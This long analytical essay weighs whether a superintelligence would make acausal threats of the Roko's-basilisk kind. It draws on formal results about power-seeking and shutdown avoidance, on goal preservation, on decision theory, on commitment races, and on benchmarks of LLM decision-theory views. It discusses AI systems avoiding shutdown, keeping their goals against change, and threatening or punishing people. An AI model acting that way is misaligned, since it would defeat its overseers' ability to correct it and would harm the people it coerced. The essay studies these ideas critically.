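*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this idea using a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards.

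Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state *s* by averaging over possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the discounted total reward that an optimal policy earns from *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state where the agent can stay for good or move to a neighbouring state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

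They then show that optimal policies tend to keep options open. As an invented example, suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and must end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in a library, or in a garden. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is optimal in the other four. With 999 places to go besides being switched off, shutting down would be optimal in only one in 1,000 of the possible assignments.

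To determine what "most" reward functions favour, Turner and colleagues start with any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states, and count how many of the results favour each action. They conclude that agents maximising average reward would usually avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, few reward functions resemble the game's own scoring, but most still favour avoiding an immediate death because a living player can reach thousands of different outcomes.

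These results apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are rarely like this and that trained systems are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise. They also conjecture, without proving it, that agents that care a great deal about the future would accumulate resources at others' expense.

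Thorstad also examines an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent distributes resources among regions of the universe. An agent that doesn't care what happens in a region will strip that region of resources whenever doing so lets the agent achieve more elsewhere. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and compares the agent's attitude to his own toward the coffee beans he grinds every morning. The model is a reason to worry about an indifferent superintelligence, but not to expect it to punish anyone.

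### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts the theorems but disputes how people use them, chiefly to argue that AI will permanently disempower humanity. He distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So showing that power is useful for a goal doesn't show how much an agent would sacrifice to get power.

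He also objects to counting reward functions as though nobody chose them. An agent that can help an old lady across the road could also mug, insult or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values a moral person assigns to these four acts would rank one of the last three highest, but that is no reason to expect a moral person to mistreat her. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think avoiding bad forms of power-seeking may still be hard.

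In another objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. Each state consists of some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than the rest of the environment, so the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

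One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are nearly alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but if it is right, we can't predict what the agent will do without knowing how it values particular states, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary. Rejecting the reply means accepting that designers could make most such agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland to enter. Either way, the number of outcomes available to an agent is a poor guide to what it will do.

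### Desires drawn at random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what we could predict about a superintelligence if we knew nothing about its desires. He calls the agent Sia and represents its desires by a function *D* that gives each possible world *W* a number *D*(*W*). The better a world satisfies Sia's desires, the higher the number. We then draw these numbers at random under three conditions:

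- We expect every world to satisfy Sia equally well, with the same average *μ*.
- A number above *μ* by any given amount is as likely as a number below *μ* by that amount.
- Learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

Sia chooses the act *A* with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over all worlds of *D*(*W*) × *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*), where *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*) is the probability of *W* on the supposition that Sia does *A*. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about how to calculate these probabilities, but both can use the formula, and Gallow says that functional decision theory fits it too.

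He first proves that in any single decision, Sia's desires are as likely to favour *A* over *B* as *B* over *A*. This holds however we describe the two acts, even if one is "acquire resources" and the other is "dance the Macarena". With three or more acts, some may be more likely than others to come out best. But when the description of each world includes which act Sia chose, every act has at least a 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup> chance of coming out best, where *n* is the number of acts, so the minimum for three acts is 25%.

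Gallow finds three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance, if the numbers *D*(*W*) follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every world. An act certain to lead to one world gives Sia that world's full value, while an act that could lead equally to any of four worlds gives Sia the average of their values, which varies only half as much. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best of several options, and also more likely to be the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations the effect is modest, and Sia's chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

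When Sia makes a series of decisions, the second bias favours choices that lead to more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. If the value it places on each prize is drawn independently at random from the same distribution, the first is its favourite only one time in ten, so it usually waits.

Sia's third bias is towards keeping its desires. Suppose that Sia would choose *a* if it changed them, but could choose either *a* or *b* if it kept them. It then compares the one outcome of changing them with the better of the two outcomes of keeping them. If all three values come from the same random distribution, keeping them is better about two times in three.

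| Bostrom's convergent means | Why it might help | What Gallow finds with random desires |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can keep working towards its goal | No general bias |
| Keeping its goals | Its future self will work towards the same things | A bias in many simple decisions |
| Improving its thinking | It will make better decisions | No general bias, and perhaps a slight one against, because the results are hard to foresee |
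| Developing technology | It can produce more from what it has | The same as for improving its thinking |
| Acquiring resources | It can use them for almost any goal | No general bias |

A bias towards having more choices doesn't make Sia want to survive. Gallow gives the example of a form of Russian roulette in which the safe option ends the game, while a player who takes a one-in-six risk of death and survives gets to choose again. Sia is more likely to take the risk because it can lead to more choices. Gallow adds that "more likely" need not mean "likely". Someone picking a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

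Even the result about keeping desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow's model is best understood as a description of complete ignorance about a machine's desires. A machine that values a world full of paperclips will probably also value a world with one paperclip fewer, but his third condition rules out inferring anything about its desire for one world from its desire for the other. He accepts random desires for the sake of argument, and grants that training a machine for a task might well make it more likely to want to do that task. His results therefore show that anyone who predicts that a machine will seek resources needs to know something about its desires or the decision it faces, and can't rely on its rationality alone. They don't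 show that real machines are unlikely to seek resources.

### Wanting to have been created

Roko's threat requires a superintelligence that cares how soon people created it, or how likely they were to do so. None of Bostrom's five instrumental goals includes this concern. Continuing to exist gives an agent more time to achieve its goal, but its creation is already in the past. A machine could therefore resist shutdown without caring when people built it.

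The premise still has some merit for machines with open-ended goals. Ten more years of production would usually mean more paperclips, so a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible would prefer a history in which people had built it earlier. So would machines with many other open-ended goals. Machines with limited goals might not. Gallow imagines a superintelligence that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would gain nothing from existing years before anyone wanted the milk.

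But even the paperclip machine wouldn't necessarily want people to have hurried. It values paperclips, so another machine with the same goal would suit it just as well, and it would be worse off if haste had led people to build a machine with a different goal. Suppose it expects a billion productive years. Starting ten years earlier would add only about one part in 100 million to its output. If hurrying would have raised the chance of a different goal by even one in a million, the expected loss would be about 100 times the gain. Such a machine would mostly want people to have built something that shared its goal. A target today can't easily tell which actions would make that more likely, especially since rival machines might want opposite things from her.

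Even if a superintelligence wishes people had built it sooner, that wish need not affect what it does. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent compares policies by the rewards they will earn from its current state onwards. Adding a bonus for early creation raises every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. However strongly the agent prefers a different past, that preference gives it no reason to punish anyone.

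Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. On one existing account, promoting a goal means making it more likely. A machine that already exists would then seem unable to promote its own past creation, because nothing it does can change when it was created.

Under logical decision theory, however, the bonus need not be the same for every policy. If people in the past foresaw the machine's policy and responded to it, early creation could be more likely under a policy of punishing refusers (probability *E*<sub>1</sub>) than under one of punishing nobody (probability *E*<sub>0</sub>). The wish adds *B* × (*E*<sub>1</sub> − *E*<sub>0</sub>) to the value of punishing. When tracking is zero, the difference is also zero, and even a strong wish has no effect on that value.

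Random desires don't make a machine favor early creation either. Gallow's formula can accommodate logical decision theory, but in his model Sia is as likely to prefer a world where people created it late as one where they created it early. Predicting a preference for early creation with better than even odds requires assuming that the machine has an open-ended goal or one that refers to its own creation. The April 2026 post that calls the threat an open question makes such an assumption. It replaces Roko's benevolent machine with one whose goal depends on its own existence, and says that many people who take misaligned AI seriously expect something like this. The post therefore assumes the desire in describing the machine, and instrumental convergence does nothing to establish it.

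### Deals that start in the future

A superintelligence would also need a reason to care about its influence on the past. The April 2026 post quotes a LessWrong commenter who argued that instrumental convergence doesn't supply one. The commenter said an agent might find it useful to become the sort that makes acausal deals, but only for deals that start after it changes.

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills box B only if it expects an agent to take that box and leave box A. Suppose an agent starts out following causal decision theory and can rewrite its own program on Tuesday. If a predictor examines it on Wednesday, rewriting itself to take only box B will cause the predictor to fill that box. If the predictor examined it on Monday, rewriting itself can't change what is already in the box. By its own standards, the agent should therefore rewrite itself to take one box from Wednesday's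 predictor but keep taking both from Monday's. People deciding today whether to help build a superintelligence are like Monday's predictor, because they make their predictions before it can rewrite itself.

The post's author accepts this if convergence means agreement on useful causes, but finds that definition too narrow. The author says Newcomb's problem reveals connections that aren't causal, so a class of superintelligences that wanted to exist in as many possible worlds as they could might find a policy of punishment useful. The author also says that agents following causal decision theory wouldn't be the most effective in a universe where time could loop back on itself. In the original exchange, the reply to a similar point was that we don't seem to live in such a universe, so there is little reason to design an AI for one.

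The author's reply describes what a superintelligence might do if it already followed a logical decision theory and wanted to have existed in more worlds. The commenter's argument was about whether agents would come to reason this way without being designed to. If designers did build this reasoning in, the commenter's argument wouldn't protect anyone, because the agent would never have followed causal decision theory. But a target would then have to know which decision theory the designers had chosen.

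It isn't clear that an agent that keeps to its plans would act as though it could influence the past. Gallow describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which Sia, a hypothetical superintelligence, can hand over one paperclip. A predictor who is never wrong has already given Sia 100 paperclips if it foresaw that Sia would do so. If Sia follows evidential decision theory, it will hand over the paperclip as long as it doesn't know the prediction. Once it knows, it would only lose a paperclip by doing so. A "resolute" Sia, which chooses the best plan at the outset and keeps to it, will give up the paperclip even after learning the prediction. But Gallow notes that it wouldn't do so if it started out knowing the prediction, because it would never have had the chance to adopt the plan.

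A superintelligence that had a record of human history when it began to reason would be in much the same position, because it would already know who had helped and who hadn't. To punish people in order to influence whether they helped, it would have to judge its policy as if it hadn't yet learned this, as updateless decision theory recommends. Some superintelligences might do so, but an agent can be good at achieving its goals from now on without reasoning that way.

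### Guessing the values of distant minds

Some writers try to infer the values of minds they will never meet, usually to cooperate with them. Bostrom mentions an agent that follows evidential decision theory and believes that others like it exist elsewhere in the universe. Because its own choice is evidence about theirs, it might adopt the goal of helping them, as a sign that they had decided to help it. He adds that it could get the same result without changing its goals, by acting at each moment as if it had changed them.

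Critch suggests thinking about what distant civilisations value as a group, because a civilisation that knew this could produce something many others would reward. He expects some values to be about as simple as an interest in paperclips but much more widely shared. A reader of *Acausal normalcy* asked how much this differs from Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds, an existing proposal that also doesn't require agents to simulate each other.

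These approaches make the problem easier by focusing on minds that resemble the reasoner's, or on values that very different minds would share. A person's own choices give her some evidence about how beings like her would choose, but she can't use them in the same way as evidence about a mind far above the human level. A particular machine's wish that people had built it sooner is also unlikely to be a widely shared value, since a machine elsewhere would have no obvious reason to care when people on Earth built this one.

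The April 2026 post considers whether shared norms would lead superintelligences to leave people alone. The author finds the idea comforting but worries that humans might not count as parties to them, much as people leave other animals out of their own agreements. That is a fair reason not to rely on the norms for protection. But leaving humans out of its agreements would not make a machine wish it had existed sooner, just as people who ignore the interests of cattle don't usually want to punish them for anything their ancestors failed to do.

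## Can we tell whether it would make threats and carry them out?

Someone who knew exactly what a superintelligence wanted would still have to work out how it would treat people who refused to help. Suppose a machine wants only paperclips and nothing can change that. If a target helps it, she loses 10 and the machine gains 10. If she refuses, the machine can punish her, which would make her lose 100 and the machine lose 1. The numbers are invented, and the units don't matter. Now suppose the target has refused, and the machine knows it.

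### After a refusal

If the machine follows causal decision theory, it doesn't punish her, because punishing her would lower its payoff by 1 and couldn't change a choice she has already made. It could have a reason to punish her if other targets were still deciding and would hear about it, just as a shopkeeper might prosecute one thief to deter others. But Roko's superintelligence would be punishing people for not helping to create it, and once it existed, nobody would still be making that choice.

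Evidential decision theory gives the same answer, because once the machine knows that she refused, punishing her is evidence only that it will lose 1.

A machine that follows a logical decision theory may punish her. In the updateless version, it follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned of her refusal. Suppose half of all targets like her would pay if the machine's policy was to punish refusers, and none would pay otherwise. The policy is then worth an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 per target, while leaving everyone alone is worth nothing. The machine therefore punishes her, even though doing so loses money. If targets' choices didn't track the machine's policy, punishing refusers would only lose money.

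However, the machine punishes only the targets on whom the policy didn't work. If it could predict who would refuse no matter what it did, it could exempt them and save itself the effort. With a perfect model of every target, it would never have to punish anyone, because everyone the threat could influence would already have given in. It would follow through only if its model was wrong or a target's choice was partly random. So a superintelligence that understood people very well might rarely carry out a threat, although this wouldn't help the people who gave in.

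### How a refusal policy works

If the machine exempts people who would refuse anyway, a target has a reason to be one of them. She can choose her policy the way the machine chooses its own, by asking what would happen if the other side foresaw it.

| | Target gives in to threats | Target refuses all threats |
|---|---|---|
| Machine punishes refusers | Machine gains 10, target loses 10 | Machine loses 1, target loses 100 |
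| Machine leaves refusers alone | Nothing changes hands | Nothing changes hands |

Two combinations in this table are stable, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own policy. In one, the machine punishes refusers and the target gives in. In the other, the target refuses all threats and the machine leaves her alone. Even if both agents were perfectly rational and knew each other's goals, they couldn't tell from the table which combination they would end up in. Each would like the other to adapt to its policy.

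No formal result shows which policies agents using logical decision theories would settle on. When Yudkowsky told LessWrong readers in 2010 to ignore blackmail, he called this obvious but said proving it would take a better-developed theory. Wei Dai, the cryptographer who developed updateless decision theory, later wrote that he had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. He was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory.

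Refusing also works only against threateners who take the target's policy into account. Suppose a fraction *f* of the threateners she might face threaten everyone and punish anyone who refuses, while the rest threaten only people who would give in. She loses 10 each time if she gives in, and an average of 100 × *f* if she refuses. Refusing is therefore better if *f* is below 10%. If the punishment were a loss of 1,000,000, refusing would be better only if *f* were below one in 100,000. This calculation doesn't show how a person could estimate *f* without a model of the threateners.

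Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who has written often about such conflicts, distinguishes being exploited from being harmed. A threatener exploits someone only if it benefits, so it can't exploit a person who never gives in, though it can still harm her. A critic replied that a threatener might harm her without being foolish. It might have committed earlier to carrying out its threats because it expected to benefit, and then kept that commitment even with a target who wouldn't give in.

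In his 2010 comment, Yudkowsky also mentions that a well-designed superintelligence could step in as a third party and cancel out whatever a threatener had gained from people who gave in to a real threat. Threatening would then gain nothing, so no policy of punishment could be worthwhile. This would require the third party to exist and be able to tell who had acted under a real threat and what difference they had made.

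### Unfair demands

Deciding when to refuse is harder if two sides have something to divide and disagree about what is fair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10. The other either accepts, or refuses and leaves both with nothing. A responder who considers only the consequences of her answer will accept $1, since that is better than nothing. A proposer who knows this can demand $9.

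Yudkowsky's solution is to accept unfair offers some of the time. Suppose the responder thinks an equal split of $5 each is fair, and the proposer demands $6. She agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer gets slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, which is no better than asking for $5. If he demands *d* dollars, where *d* is more than 5, she agrees with a probability slightly below 5/*d*.

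| Proposer demands | Responder agrees (just under) | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Lost to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Always agrees | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

The responder gives up some money to do this. When the proposer demands $6, she averages $3.33, but she would get $4 if she always agreed. She still does better than someone who refuses all unequal splits. If the proposer honestly believes that $6 is fair, the two still reach an agreement about five times in six.

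The proposer can't get around this rule by committing first. People discussing the game sometimes imagine a rock with "$9" painted on it, a demand that can't be lowered however the responder behaves. If she always gave in to rocks, anyone could profit by sending one. Under Yudkowsky's rule, sending the rock earns just under $5 on average, slightly less than asking for half.

In a pure threat, the threatener contributes nothing to be divided, so its fair share is presumably zero. If *G* is what it gains when the target complies and *k* is what it loses by punishing her, the corresponding rule is for her to give in with a probability below *k*/(*G* + *k*), so that the threatener loses on average. For the paperclip machine, this limit is 1/11. If the machine expected to lose only a millionth as much from punishing her as it hoped to gain, the probability would have to be below about one in a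 million, which is almost the same as always refusing.

The rule still depends on knowing what is fair. When two strangers divide $10, five dollars each is an obvious answer, but many disputes don't have one. One LessWrong commenter asked whether players should revise their idea of fairness if others often reject their offers, but wasn't sure they could do so without becoming exploitable again. Dai's objection was more general. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in a particular game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that into a decision theory, even an informal one.

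### Racing to commit first

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Kokotajlo describes what could happen among agents with no such defence. He considers "consequentialists", agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. They will threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and will usually give in to a credible threat themselves. If two of them meet, the one that commits first has a large advantage.

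His example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it in time to swerve. If both throw their wheels out at the same time, they crash.

A commitment race depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, not on clock time. An agent that works out what another has committed to will tend to adapt to it. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before thinking much about what others might do, even though more thought would lead to a better commitment. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once.

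He imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. But they define bullying slightly differently. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war.

These definitions can conflict. Suppose two machines are dividing ten units of a resource, and the second can use at most five. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, so each gets five. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have received, so the first gets about 6.7 of a possible ten and the second about 3.3 of a possible five. If the first machine demands 6.7 units in good faith and the second believes in the Nash solution, the second will think it is being bullied. By Yudkowsky's rule,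 it would agree about three times in four, but if it has already committed itself to severe punishment, they fight.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among humans. He replies that an AI could make a lifelong commitment just by altering its code, and could more easily convince others that the commitment was real. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against, or might care less about their reputation because they doubt that other powerful agents exist. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and describes his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held.

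Yudkowsky thinks that such races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. He is especially suspicious of arguments in which the agent with less computing power wins because it stopped thinking sooner. Kokotajlo replied that agents who deserve to be called rational will probably handle these situations well, but he wasn't confident that the AI systems people build would. They might start as consequentialists, or become consequentialists early on, and get caught in a race before they could improve their reasoning.

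Kokotajlo also sees reasons for optimism. An agent that understands commitment races has a reason to stop being a consequentialist of this kind, and one that expects others to resist bullying has less reason to bully. Most real agents, including AI systems trained on human culture, will have picked up some defences against exploitation. The critic doubts that these defences are reliable. A would-be exploiter could conclude that compromising would weaken its bargaining power, and adopt its own fixed rule against being fair. It might even refuse to learn that its targets don't give in, because knowing this would also weaken its position.

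Another participant pointed out that humans often give in to threats, and AI systems that learn from humans might be no better at resisting them. That would make threats more useful to a superintelligence that targeted such systems.

The question is unsettled. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an agent could easily resist influence at a distance by committing itself before simulating the other agent. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The revised claim is that if both sides race to commit and their commitments conflict slightly, the proposed solution can keep the conflict from becoming a disaster.

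These arguments imply that an ordinary person who refuses threats on principle, and has never tried to model a particular threatener, has in effect committed herself first. A superintelligence that later learns of her refusal and considers only consequences will adapt by leaving her alone. An updateless one might not treat her refusal as settled, because it chooses its policy as though it hadn't yet learned about her. It would have a reason to punish her only if its policy could have made people like her choose differently.

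### Commitments that depend on private information

Two agents that want to avoid a fight may still end up in one if each knows something the other doesn't, such as how much it would lose by fighting. A machine that could easily win a war has a reason to say so, but a weak one may say the same to seem strong. Revealing the truth can also be dangerous if the other side uses it to demand more.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can disclose private information conditionally, for example only to an agent that has committed not to exploit it. Earlier research on programs such as FairBot that read each other's code mostly assumed that neither side had any private information.

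DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem, a type of result that identifies outcomes players could sustain without any of them having a reason to deviate. The theorem gives sufficient conditions for efficient outcomes to be possible. An outcome is efficient if, even after everyone's private information is known, no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. A war is not efficient if both sides could have avoided it by agreeing to its likely result in advance. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe programs that implement these commitments, and show that the programs form an approximate equilibrium, in which no player expects to gain more than a small amount by switching programs.

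Their result suggests that sufficiently transparent AI systems could avoid some damaging fights, but it doesn't show that they will. The table for the paperclip machine has two stable combinations, and proving that one is stable doesn't rule out the other. A person also can't exchange information on these terms with a machine that doesn't exist yet, because she can't verify what it has committed itself to.

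### Norms among distant minds

Critch doubts that clear reasoning about distant agents leads to a world of threats. He thinks civilisations too far apart to communicate could still share norms, because each can work out what others in the same position would support. He compares this to moral philosophy, in which people reflect on what beings like themselves should do. These norms need not involve an endless regress, for the same reason that Payor's lemma takes only six lines to prove.

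The norms Critch considers most likely to be widespread protect boundaries. A boundary, in his sense, is something that separates one region from another, such as a cell membrane, a firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means approaching it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. He suggests that civilisations should get our consent before sending copies of themselves or their ideas into our surroundings. Extorting someone from a distance would seem to violate such a norm, since the extorter tries to control her conduct through her own thoughts without her consent. Critch also suggests that civilisations could enforce norms by refusing certain kinds of trade.

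If many superintelligences shared these norms, a threatener would risk losing the cooperation of all the others. But Critch strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey the norms. He compares them to human norms, which people often break. A commenter also argued that a more powerful agent has less to gain from cooperation. An agent that knew it was the most powerful might have no interest in cooperating, although few agents could be sure of that.

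The April 2026 post defines such norms as rules that benefit every mind in a group if most of the group obeys them. Under this definition, the norms could leave humans out, because superintelligences might limit the group to minds that can take part fluently in such reasoning, which humans probably can't. The post compares this to how people exclude other animals from bargaining because the animals can't explain what is inconsistent about how we treat them.

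One reply is that a norm against harming any mind is simpler than one with an exception for less fluent minds, so more minds would arrive at it. The post's response is that simplicity can't be the only thing that counts, or every mind would be preoccupied with elementary logic. Another reply is that even a superintelligence might worry about minds as far above it as it is above us, and so have a reason to support norms that protect the weak. According to the post, this is possible but unclear. Both criticisms seem fair, and human history gives little reason to assume that the powerful will extend their norms to everyone.

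However, the comparison with animals also weakens the threat. Farmers do use conditional punishment on cattle, in electric fences. A fence works because a cow touches the wire, gets a shock and learns to stay away. It would have no effect on a cow that had never met one, and no farmer would try to influence her by shocking other cows in secret. An acausal threat works only if the target can follow the threatener's reasoning. If humans reason too poorly to count as parties to the norms, they may also reason too poorly to be worth threatening. The argument in the April 2026 post works only if humans understand enough to be threatened but too little to be protected by the norms. Such a level of understanding may exist, but the animal analogy doesn't show that humans are at it.

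### What language models recommend

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions to test how AI systems reason about decision theory. The questions concern Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents will do. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the dataset is now called DTBench and contains 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test whether a model understands the subject. The other 130 ask what the model favours, such as whether it would take one box or both in Newcomb's problem.

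*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of both kinds of question. One question with a correct answer asks whether Alice, who will face a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should wear a sleep mask. The mask could matter because seeing the contents might change which boxes she takes, and the predictor would foresee that. One opinion question asks whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies when one chooses first but the other can't see the choice.

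Recent models understand the subject well. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly, while random guessing would score 40%.

Researchers found that models with a better understanding of decision theory tend to prefer evidential to causal decision theory. In a later comparison, the correlation between a model's score and its preference against causal decision theory was about 0.8 across all the models, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It was 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. When researchers asked directly which theory was correct, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in all 100 trials.

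The researchers say the cause of the correlation is unclear, so it may not mean that smarter systems are discovering the right theory, or that a superintelligence would favour it too. Newer models may have read more text from LessWrong, where logical decision theories are popular, or learned from other models that had. Some answers also seem to reflect deference to experts. In one informal test, Fable 5 took both boxes under the usual wording, but only one when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

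Another group of researchers showed that training can change these opinions as a side effect. They trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. If both cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, each got nothing. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. The researchers took a batch of the model's answers to the same prompt, scored each by the average number of points it would get against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the batch's average.

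This method favours defection even though the players are copies. If a fraction *p* of the other answers cooperate, a cooperating answer scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, while a defecting answer scores 2*p*. Defecting averages one point more whatever *p* is, so the training strengthens whatever reasoning led to it, and that reasoning is often causal decision theory.

After 70 rounds of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory was correct, even in abstract discussion. On DTBench's opinion questions, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and two switched the other way. The researchers designed the training to produce this effect using few resources, and think ordinary training would probably exert much weaker pressure. Still, the result shows that a model's stated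 decision theory can depend on details of its training unrelated to whether the theory is right.

A model's score on DTBench's opinion questions is also little help in predicting what it would do about a target who is already known to have refused, which is the case that matters most to someone wondering about acausal threats. Evidential decision theory and the functional and updateless theories give the same answers to most of these questions, but they can differ in that case, because an evidential agent would leave the target alone and an updateless one might not.

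Models' actions may also differ from what they say. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* finds that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate, which is some evidence about how they act. But cooperating with a similar agent is very different from punishing a dissimilar one for something it did in the past. A superintelligence might also be a different kind of system, and it could revise its decision theory as it learned more. Even if we knew it would follow functional decision theory, as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol recommend, we still wouldn't know whether it would threaten people or expect them to refuse.

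## Do opposite possible threats cancel out?

Interstice, the participant who had called chess a special case, replied to the LessWrong user who asked in January 2026 for a reason not to worry. Interstice asked him to imagine two future machines that hate each other. Machine A would punish people who didn't help to create it, and machine B would punish people who did. If we can't tell which is more likely, fear of A gives us a reason to help and fear of B gives us an equally good reason not to. This is an example of the cancellation argument, which holds that opposite possible threats are equally likely, so none of them should influence what we do.

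Interstice also suggested that future humans might run vast numbers of simulations of people alive today, and reward or punish them for having helped such machines. The actual outcome would probably be stranger than anything on the list. Interstice concluded that threatening us is pointless, because we don't know what a threatener would want us to do. Schelling's witness in custody is safe from threats for a similar reason.

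Another participant asked why nobody worries about a machine that punishes people for wasting time on this question, or one that rewards them for it with unlimited free ice cream. Someone else thought that some machines might regret existing, and might wish not to exist much more strongly than other machines wish to exist. The same person pointed out that two nearly identical stories about a vengeful machine can support opposite actions.

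### A difference of one in a million

Some invented numbers show what the argument has to establish. Suppose punishment would do a target 10⁹ units of harm, and her chance of being punished is 2 in a million if she refuses to help machine A and 1 in a million if she complies. Complying then lowers her expected harm from 2,000 units to 1,000, before counting what she gives up by complying. If the two probabilities are reversed, complying raises her expected harm by 1,000 units.

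| | Chance of punishment for refusing | Chance of punishment for complying | Value of complying, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A is the greater danger | 2 in a million | 1 in a million | +1,000 |
| The dangers are equal | 1.5 in a million | 1.5 in a million | 0 |
| Machine B is the greater danger | 1 in a million | 2 in a million | −1,000 |

Making the harm larger doesn't help her decide. It raises the value of the right choice and the loss from the wrong one by the same factor, but she still doesn't know which choice is right. It also makes smaller differences in probability matter. If she loses 10 units by complying, complying is worthwhile once the chance of punishment for refusing exceeds the chance of punishment for complying by 1 in 100 million. When both chances are about one in a million, that is a relative difference of about 1%. If the harm were a thousand times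 greater, a relative difference of 0.001% would be enough.

Nobody has a way to estimate these probabilities that precisely. The user who asked the question thought that responding to the threat almost certainly changed the chance of something significant by more than 1 in 1,000. Another participant's best guess was closer to 1 in 10 billion, give or take a factor of 100. The two figures differ by a factor of ten million, and neither person had observations to check them against.

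### Is the familiar threat likelier?

The user, who later wrote *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, agreed that we don't know enough to be confident about what threateners would want, but denied that the probabilities of opposite threats therefore cancel out. He thought a machine that punishes people for refusing to obey it is simpler, and so more likely, than one that punishes them for obeying.

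He also called the familiar threat a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. Interstice replied that what stands out to largely clueless humans will have very little effect on which machine comes to exist. The user accepted this, but thought that what stands out to humans could still affect what a machine chooses to do. An acausal threat can influence only people who think of it, and many more people have thought about machine A than about machine B.

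This is a fair point about the two machines' motives, because B would gain nothing by punishing people who had never considered it. But anyone who understands Roko's argument can think of the opposite threat fairly quickly. Being well known also has a drawback for A, since most people who have heard of its threat have ignored it.

The user next replied that the machines people might build are not a random sample of all possible minds. They would come from the same planet and similar technology, so their values would probably be correlated. His example was a machine that wants to fill the universe with spherical planets made of water. A machine with exactly the opposite goal would be harder to specify, and so less likely.

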